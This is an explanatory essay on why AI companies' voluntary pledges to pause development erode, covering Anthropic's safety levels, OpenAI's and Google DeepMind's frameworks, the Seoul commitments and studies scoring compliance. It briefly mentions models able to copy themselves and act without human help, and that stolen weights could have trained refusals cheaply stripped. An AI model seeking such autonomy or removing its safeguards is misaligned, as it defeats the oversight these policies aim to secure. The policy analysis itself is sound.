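# Self-binding commitments to pause or restrict AI development, and why they erode

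## What makes a promise to stop binding on the company that makes it?

A self-binding commitment is a promise an actor makes to try to limit its own later choices, because it expects to be tempted to choose otherwise. Since 2023, several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have promised that if their systems became dangerous enough, they would hold back a product or stop building the next one until they had protections in place. The promises were voluntary, and the companies kept the power to rewrite them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023 and used that power in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) replaced commitments that implied a pause with goals the company thought it could achieve on its own.

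### Models, frameworks and pledges

The promises cover two activities, training and deployment. In training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful text, code or images. A large training run occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Deployment means putting the model to use, either by customers through an app or by the company's own staff. If a company withholds a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) from customers, the weights are still on its computers, where a thief could copy them, so a pause in deployment alone leaves some of the danger. A pause in training is more restrictive and costs the company more, because it also delays every later product.

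Companies set out their promises in a safety framework, a published policy on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. The promise to delay is the pause pledge, and the level of ability that triggers it is the capability threshold.

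In Karnofsky's example, a person has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. A model reaches the threshold if its advice could give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot manage this should neither deploy nor even store the model. In practice, that means pausing development when tests show that its models are getting close to the threshold.

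### Why an actor would tie its own hands

In Homer's *Odyssey*, 12.154–164, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew bind him to the mast, and he tells them beforehand what to do if he begs for release: "tie me fast with yet more bonds." He expects the song to spoil his judgment, so he leaves the decision to his crew, who can't hear it because their ears are plugged with wax. The political theorist Jon Elster took the story as his model of self-binding. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he says that people bind themselves against passion, changes in what they want, and time inconsistency by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it or keeping themselves ignorant of it.

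Time inconsistency probably fits companies best, because it doesn't require anyone to act irrationally. A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best plan today but will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. The economists Kydland and Prescott illustrate this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that the land stay empty, and nobody would build houses there if they believed the government would never put up levees. But everyone can foresee that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them, so people build houses and army engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let anyone copy it, but if inventors expected the government to do that, they would invent less.

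In Kydland and Prescott's mathematical model, an official who makes a new choice in the second period ignores how expectations about that period affected what people did in the first, because those effects are already in the past. Kydland and Prescott add that the officials need not be stupid or evil.

A pause pledge works in much the same way. Many of its benefits to the company come early. People who worry about AI risk agree to work there, officials and customers place some trust in it, and engineers start on the safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold three years later, the company already has those benefits, and only the downsides of stopping remain. Managers who reconsider the question in good faith may well decide to continue development.

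A company might even be right to break its pledge. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the poem, they should trust the one who asked to be tied to the mast, because the song kills. A company that reaches the threshold set in its pledge has more money at stake than when it wrote the pledge, but it also knows more about the model. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, relies on the second point. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that in a field that changes this fast, a binding commitment can hold a company to measures that do little for safety, and that good commitments proved harder to write than he had thought. This seems a strong argument against fixing detailed technical requirements years ahead, but a weaker one against promising, for example, to wait while an outsider checks the results, which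 takes much less foresight.

A company's promise also binds people who did not make it. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. Executives who publish a pledge are binding product teams, investors and their own successors, some of whom never agreed to it and may later have the votes to remove it.

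In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes the essential move in making such a promise stick as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice." His example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him when he says he will go no higher, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

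Schelling also points out that the seller can try to undo this commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the third party accepts, the buyer is no longer bound, however large the forfeit.

### Five features that decide how far a promise binds

For a promise to keep binding a company, outsiders have to be able to see the event that triggers it. Schelling advises tying a threat to visible deeds and leaving as little room as possible for discretion, even if the line is then somewhat arbitrary. For example, a penalty for carrying weapons is easier to apply than one for intending to use them. He describes how the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan ignored this principle in 1950, when it announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked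 afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the announcement was not believable. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but a model's ability to coach a novice through weapons production mostly shows up in tests, which the developer usually runs.

Someone other than the company making the promise should judge whether its condition has been met. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky, an Anthropic insider, says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments, though he is not a neutral witness.

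A promise binds a company only if it is hard to change. *Constitutions as Constraints*, the second chapter of Elster's book, quotes Spinoza on the Persians, who worshipped their kings as gods but did not let them repeal established laws. Kydland and Prescott suggest a milder constraint, a two-year delay before any new rule of economic policy takes effect. They also want rules simple enough that everyone notices when an official departs from them. In a company's framework, the difficulty of changing a commitment depends on the revision clause, which lets the company make changes and specifies who must approve them.

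A promise binds a company only if the company loses something by breaking it. That can be money, but for most companies it is reputation. Schelling points out that a pledge of reputation works only with publicity, because the audience must learn both what the company promised and what happened. A company that keeps its test results secret therefore risks rather little of its reputation.

Finally, someone must be able to enforce the promise. Political theorists face this problem with constitutions. An ordinary promise has a second party who can complain, whereas a promise to oneself has no one to enforce it, according to a summary of Stephen Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. Schelling similarly observes that a corporation benefits from its "right" to be sued, because people who can sue it are willing to lend to it and sign contracts with it. A policy on a company's website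 does not by itself give anyone the power to sue. Ulysses could rely on his crew because they were strong enough to hold him and could not hear the song. Employees and directors who own shares in the company are more exposed to the temptation to break its promise.

### The price of each way out

A simple inequality ties these features together. Let *g* be what the company gains by continuing when its pledge tells it to stop, and let *c* be what it loses by breaking the pledge. The pledge holds when

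*c* > *g*.

In Schelling's example the buyer could gain at most $4,000 by giving in and would forfeit $5,000, so the bet holds. Now suppose the company may amend the pledge instead, at a cost *r*. It will take whichever exit is cheaper, so the pledge holds only when

min(*c*, *r*) > *g*.

Suppose a company has promised to pause training for six months if a model crosses a threshold. When a model does, continuing is worth $4 billion in sales and market position. Openly breaking the promise would cost $6 billion, as customers leave, researchers resign and regulators take an interest. If that were the only way out, the company would pause. But its board can also amend the policy by majority vote, which would cost about $1 billion through a week of bad press and a few resignations. That is less than the $4 billion gained by continuing, so the board amends the policy and training goes on. Even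 a $60 billion penalty for breach would not change this, because the board could still amend. A more effective change would be to make amendments take effect only after a year, since the six-month pause would be over before the company could escape it.

The expected loss from breaking a promise depends on the chance that someone notices. If outsiders have an even chance of finding out, a $6 billion loss counts as $3 billion, and this company would break the promise even if it could not amend it. A pledge with a heavy penalty is therefore weaker if outsiders cannot see when its trigger has been met, or if whoever judges compliance is friendly to the company.

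The gain from continuing, *g*, also changes over time. A company usually makes its pledge when the dangerous model is years away and the business is small. If *g* doubles to $8 billion by the time of the test, a cost of breach that was once sufficient no longer is. *g* also depends on whether competitors stop too. It can include more than profit, since managers may sincerely believe that the world is safer with their company at the frontier. It can even be negative, when a company would rather stop anyway because it fears what the model would do. Such a company doesn't need a pledge to stop, so we learn little from its stopping about whether the pledge would have held.

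Amending a commitment usually damages trust. After Anthropic's revision, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now treated AI companies' safety commitments in general as worthless, and that many expected Anthropic to make some effort but do nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. However, some of the damage falls on other companies that make similar promises, and a board considering its own company's interests has little reason to take that into account.

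### What a pledge does if nothing ever triggers it

Most of the time nothing triggers a pause pledge, and its designers hoped it would be useful even then. Karnofsky wanted such pledges to make companies work harder on safeguards, give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and help more people agree on what the dangers were. He writes that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal.

The evidence is strongest for the policy's effect inside the company. Anthropic reports that its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, part of the safeguards it activated in May 2025. Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached that level of protection without something much like the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them all a reason to cooperate. He is less sure that the work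 deserved so much effort, and he calls the results for information security mixed. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the policy's reputation, but Karnofsky's doubts suggest that his is not pure advertising.

The pledges have partly succeeded as a model for law. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that rules in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks of this general kind. But Karnofsky does not think any government has come close to requiring a pause under specified conditions.

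A pledge also signals intent to employees, customers and officials, and its binding force matters more for this purpose than Karnofsky's list of goals suggests. If a careless company could make and drop the same promise just as easily, the promise does little to help them identify a careful one. A less binding pledge may also harm the work inside the company. Karnofsky concedes that the prospect of embarrassment is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training new models, though he thinks more realistic goals can make up for it.

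### Breaking, amending and reinterpreting

A company that has promised to pause but does not want to can break the promise, amend it or reinterpret it. Suppose a model gets an alarming score on the company's test of whether it can help with biological weapons. The company breaks its promise if it accepts that the model has crossed the threshold, leaves the policy unchanged and keeps training. It amends the promise if the board uses the policy's revision clause to remove the pause pledge before training continues. It reinterprets the promise if it leaves the text unchanged but decides that the score does not count, perhaps because the model had memorized the answers.

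That last judgment could be correct. The Carnegie primer warns that models sometimes pass tests by memorizing similar tasks, so somebody has to interpret the scores. But outsiders may be unable to tell an honest interpretation from a convenient one. Schelling noted that a negotiator who has to retreat needs an excuse, preferably a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment," and vague terms supply one. Reinterpretation can be the easiest way out of a commitment because it may leave only a memo that nobody outside the company reads, whereas an amendment leaves two dated texts that anyone can compare.

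People disagree most about amendment. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at the forum LessWrong objected that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky's answer is that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said so. Both statements are true, but Karnofsky's is about what the document allowed and the commenter's is about what a promise is. Ordinarily, only the person who receives a promise can waive it, but a revision clause gives that power to the company that made the promise. A company can therefore follow its own procedure exactly and still take away something that employees or officials had relied on.

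## What did AI companies promise about stopping, and in what words?

How easily a company can reinterpret a promise depends a good deal on its wording. Before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published promises about stopping. The promises differed on what would trigger a stop, what would stop, and who would decide.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival

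OpenAI made the earliest of these promises in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. The company was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of development would become a race without enough time for safety. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

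Suppose a rival had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI would have to stop competing only if it also approved of the rival's values and safety practices and accepted that the rival was ahead. The Charter named nobody to judge these conditions, so in practice OpenAI would. The promise did not cover a careless rival in the lead or a dangerous model of OpenAI's own. It also did not require a pause in work on AGI, since OpenAI's staff would help the rival build it.

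OpenAI nevertheless treated the clause as a real safeguard. Its strategy essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, listed the clause alongside the cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published a new set of five principles that left out the Charter's promise to step aside for a safer project. The closest statement in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter on OpenAI's website still contains the promise, so the company seems to have dropped it without formally repealing it. Altman also committed in *Our principles* to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles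 change, but he did not mention the Charter's promise.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposed rules would cover the whole industry, whereas the 2018 promise applied only to OpenAI.

### Anthropic's safety levels and the first pause pledge

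ARC Evals, now called METR, is a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. It developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP). It also helped Anthropic write the first one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. In that September 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess is at ASL-1 and needs no special care. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that do not yet add significant risk.

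A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of tasks that test for early signs that it could copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The pledge, on the second page, committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. A footnote defined scaling as any broad increase in a model's abilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms, so Anthropic could not avoid the pledge by improving its models without adding chips.

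The rest of the policy mostly clears up the evasive-sounding "and/or", because it lists the safeguards for training and deployment separately. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and a government could do so only at significant expense. It also had to restrict knowledge of its training methods to the staff who needed it, define ASL-4, and design tests for ASL-4 warning signs.

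Deploying a model, even to Anthropic's own staff, required more. World-class experts had to spend at least dozens of hours on each kind of threat trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and fail. Anthropic also had to run automatic misuse detection and keep records of prompts for at least 30 days.

Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It would test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level. For example, if a model became dangerous at 600 units, the tests would trigger at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic would test the model at 99 units, it would pass, and the next test would come at 396. That test would trigger with the model still about a third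 below the dangerous level.

If a test raised an alarm before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the alarm was real. If it was, training would not resume until the company had defined the next level and put the required security in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, staff would lock down the weights, and senior managers including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them. If the test had been too sensitive, Anthropic could write a better one, but it had to update the published policy before it resumed training. The update would leave a public record, which made it harder to reinterpret a test result for convenience.

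Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep serving existing customers during one. Both steps reduce what a company loses by stopping, which makes breaking the pledge less tempting. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind made a comparable promise in the frameworks they published later.

The weakest part of the policy was ASL-4. Anthropic offered only early guesses about that level and promised to define it before training its first ASL-3 model, so it was committing to stop at a threshold it had not yet set. Anthropic would also judge its own compliance. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report every quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic mentioned outside audits only in its sketch of ASL-4.

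In 2023, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. A year later, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it summed up the 2023 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Karnofsky later said that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal. That may well be true of the designers' intentions, but readers in 2023 had good reason to take the pause as central.

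### Where OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. For example, a model that enabled anyone with an introductory biology course to create a biological threat would be rated high, and one that enabled anyone at all to create a known threat would be rated critical. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it was rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if it was rated high or below.

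These rules also applied to forecasts. In one of OpenAI's examples, staff discover a better way of prompting a model and project that the next model will reach the critical level for cyberattacks when it finishes training, within six months. OpenAI would then halt that training until it had adequate safeguards. On this point OpenAI went further than Anthropic, which also planned to forecast its models' abilities but said that the forecasts were not hard commitments.

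OpenAI's rule was looser in another respect, because its limits applied to a model's score after safeguards. A model with critical abilities could stay in development if safeguards brought its rating down to high. Anthropic classified a model by its underlying abilities, because someone who stole the weights could probably remove the model's trained refusals for less than 1 percent of the cost of training. A separate rule required OpenAI to harden its security against theft once a model's score before safeguards reached high.

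OpenAI also left itself ways to keep working. Development that improved safety could continue, and limiting a model to trusted users might count as a sufficient safeguard. Its Safety Advisory Group would look for the least disruptive measures, with a pause as the "last resort (but potentially necessary)." The group could only advise, and the chief executive or a designee could decide without the group, though the board could reverse the decision.

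*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework as a real and costly commitment but objected that nobody in the decision chain had a veto. It argued that any risky step should need approval from the technical team, the advisory group, the executives and the board. It compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when engineers could advise against going ahead but couldn't stop it. It also argued that stopping at the critical level was too late, since such a model is dangerous to have at all. OpenAI's use of forecasts partly answers this objection, but only if the forecasts are good. Another post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, first praised OpenAI for setting conditions in advance, then mostly withdrew the praise because the thresholds were so high.

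Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024, when *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced its policy. The *Frontier Safety Framework* listed seven Critical Capability Levels, the company's term for capability thresholds. One was the ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and another was the ability to fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labor. If a model reached the thresholds in early warning tests before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols."

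The second half of that sentence allowed Google DeepMind to respond to a warning by developing a more precise early warning test, its own example of an additional protocol, while training continued. The company said the purpose was to keep models from reaching a critical level without appropriate security. But it had not yet decided which safeguards each level required, and left that to future versions.

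Google DeepMind also planned to test less often than Anthropic. It aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, with a safety buffer of the same size. In the earlier example, a model that passed unnoticed at 99 units would next be tested at 594, just short of the danger point at 600. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

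### The promises compared

| Text | Trigger | Required action | Judge | Key verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious rival is close to building AGI first | Stop competing and assist the rival | None named | "commit to stop" |
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 (2023) | A model nears the next safety level before the safeguards are ready | Pause training, delay deployment, or both | Anthropic's own staff and managers | "commit to pause" |
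| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2023) | A model reaches, or is on course for, high or critical risk | High: no deployment until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: no further development until they do | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | "will not continue"; "commit to ensuring" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | A model passes early warning tests before the safeguards are ready | Put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols | None named | "would put on hold"; "aim to" |

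The verbs are only a rough guide to how much each company promised. OpenAI's Charter used "commit" for a duty that depended on OpenAI's own opinion of a rival. Google DeepMind used the softer "would", but it weakened its promise more by allowing an alternative to stopping. Anthropic promised the most about training, because it used a firm verb, set a specific test, and said what had to be ready before work resumed, at least up to ASL-3.

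No other large developer had made a comparable promise by then. Of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, only these three had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Meta and xAI were among the other signatories, so any promise they made to halt came after Seoul.

### The 2023 debate over conditional pauses

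Anthropic published its policy in a year when many people were calling for an immediate pause. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, had asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Supporters of the new policies had to explain why a pause that might never happen was better than an immediate one.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued that such policies were "pauses done right." He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He also thought that companies would more readily give up possible future profits than current ones, and that once most companies had adopted such policies, governments could impose the same rules on the rest. He admitted that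 nobody yet knew how to show that a model capable of taking over was safe, and wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap there until researchers found a way.

Karnofsky made a more reluctant case for a conditional pause. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He wrote that he would want a worldwide pause backed by regulation if everyone shared his view of the risks. Since they did not, he feared a partial pause, in which research moved to other countries or companies kept improving their algorithms and then advanced quickly when the pause ended. A conditional pause could attract people who thought the dangers were remote, or who cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. They would only have to agree that certain AI abilities would justify stopping if they ever appeared.

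One critic replied that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would let it resume. A defender pointed to the pledge on the second page and the long list of requirements for ASL-3. Anthropic had set out both the trigger and the conditions for resuming for ASL-3, as the defender suggested, but the critic's objection holds for the higher levels, which worried people most and which Anthropic had yet to define.

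The same critic had a deeper objection, which was about the burden of proof. These policies let a company continue until a test showed that its model was dangerous, when it should arguably have to show beforehand that the next model would be safe. The critic also feared that governments looking for something to announce would settle for the companies' own plan instead of stricter rules. Karnofsky acknowledged this risk and wrote that voluntary policies were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter, but he expected industry standards to serve as a minimum for lawmakers.

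A defender of the open letter questioned whether a company could be trusted to run its own pause. The competition that pushes a company to build larger models also pushes it to avoid pausing and, if it does pause, to decide quickly that the danger has passed. The defender argued that an outside body should set the limits, and that a company should have to convince that body before resuming. None of the three frameworks gave an outsider that power.

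## What did the Seoul commitments of 2024 require, and have the signatories kept them?

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already written their own safety frameworks, but hadn't addressed them to anyone in particular. At Seoul, all sixteen companies made the same promises to the two governments and accepted a deadline.

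### What the companies agreed to do

The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify and manage the risks of their frontier models. Each company agrees to assess a model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. Finally, it agrees to explain how it plans to keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model exceeds them.

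Paragraph IV contains the promise to stop. "In the extreme," the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The commitment covers training as well as release and, unlike Google DeepMind's framework, offers no alternative to a halt.

The second outcome, accountability, adds little to the first, since the companies promise only to keep the commitments already made and to assign responsibility and resources for doing so. Under the third, transparency, they promise to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing their models.

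Each company sets its own thresholds. The law firm Freshfields also read the text as asking each company to publish the point at which it would itself consider a risk intolerable. The company should take advice from "trusted actors," including its home government, but only as appropriate. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that helps novices make a known pathogen, and another sets it at a model that helps experts design a new one. If both build a model that can help novices make the known pathogen but can't help experts design a new one, the commitments require the first company to stop unless its safeguards are good enough, but allow the second to release the model.

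Shared risk thresholds might have solved this problem. As the summit closed, the UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed to develop them, including for models that could help build biological and chemical weapons. But at the end of 2025, companies were still using their own thresholds in their frameworks.

The commitments are also easy to revise. The companies noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future," and they defined those approaches as everything in the eight paragraphs. That includes the promise to stop, so a company could apparently change even that if it announced the change and gave its reasons. The commitments are voluntary, with nobody assigned to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them. They also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders could argue that its models are exempt.

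### Who met the deadline

The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia) joined later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last added signatories on February 7, 2025. Two of China's leading developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed.

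All signatories were supposed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, and Magic and Naver published theirs during 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon followed in the last days before the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and did not finish it until August.

A company could publish a document on time and still fall short of its promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline and judged that ten had not fulfilled every part of the promise. The ten included Meta and xAI, as well as Mistral, which had published nothing. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague even at the better companies.

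By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had none. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework, so it may have an unpublished one.

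A framework does not necessarily include a promise to stop. METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So at the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had written both parts of the Seoul promise into their own policies.

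### Scoring the companies

Three larger studies have scored AI companies on related questions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept the earlier promises that the White House began collecting in 2023. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts graded companies' overall safety practices.

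| Study | Sample | Criteria | Scoring | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 published frameworks | 65, in four equally weighted areas | 0 to 100 percent on each criterion; one researcher scored and others reviewed | Median 18%; Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Cohere 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies that signed the White House commitments | 30, taken word for word from eight commitments | Yes or no, from what companies had published by the end of 2024 | Mean 53%; OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
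| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | 37, in six areas | Letter grades from seven experts, on evidence up to June 3, 2026 | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; Meta D+; Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

Stelling and colleagues scored companies against a standard that no AI company yet meets, so the median of 18 percent does not mean that the typical company kept 18 percent of its Seoul promises. They say low scores may be natural in so young a field. Their comparison between companies is more informative. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from measures that at least one competitor has already written down. Stelling and colleagues have a possible conflict of interest, because their organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which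 came third.

Some of the criteria used by Stelling and colleagues closely match the Seoul text, in which the signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for measurable thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. The highest score for having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fell short was 50 percent, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI received. Google DeepMind got 25 percent or less, although METR counted it among the companies with halting conditions. METR recorded whether a framework had such a clause, while Stelling and colleagues also marked companies down for words like "may".

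They also compared successive versions of two frameworks and found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. Anthropic, by contrast, published long explanations when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's change was much larger, but the companies at Seoul had promised to explain revisions, not to avoid making them, so the smaller, unexplained changes are the clearer breach.

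The White House study is relevant here because the Seoul signatories also reaffirmed a list of practices almost identical to the eight White House commitments, and ten companies signed both. The sixteen companies in the study did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average score of 17 percent and eleven scores of zero. If those scores reflect the companies' actual security, they undermine any promise to hold back a dangerous model. But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its defenses.

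High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which companies do anyway to market their products. Two people scored each company independently and agreed on 76 percent of their first judgments. The study attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. That vagueness also gives companies a lot of room to decide for themselves whether they have kept a commitment.

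### What a good document can hide

A framework's score measures what a company has promised and how easily outsiders could catch it breaking the promise. Because the score measures conduct only indirectly, it can be too low for a company with careful engineers and a brief policy, or too high for one that writes a good policy and ignores it.

Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example. The company had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its tests. Grok 4 also scored above the thresholds in xAI's draft framework on tests of hacking ability. The final version, which xAI published the following month, omitted those thresholds, so anyone who read only that version would not know that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

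The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index looked at a wider range of evidence, including news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. This helps, but the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic and Meta reported in the survey that they had substantially implemented their frameworks, and no outsider has the access needed to confirm this. The institute also has its own views on AI policy and organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but it left the grading to independent reviewers.

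The index gives little reason to think that companies that signed at Seoul handle safety better than those that didn't. For safety frameworks, its reviewers gave a D- to both Alibaba, which never signed, and Z.ai, which did. Mistral, which also signed, got an F. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

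### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

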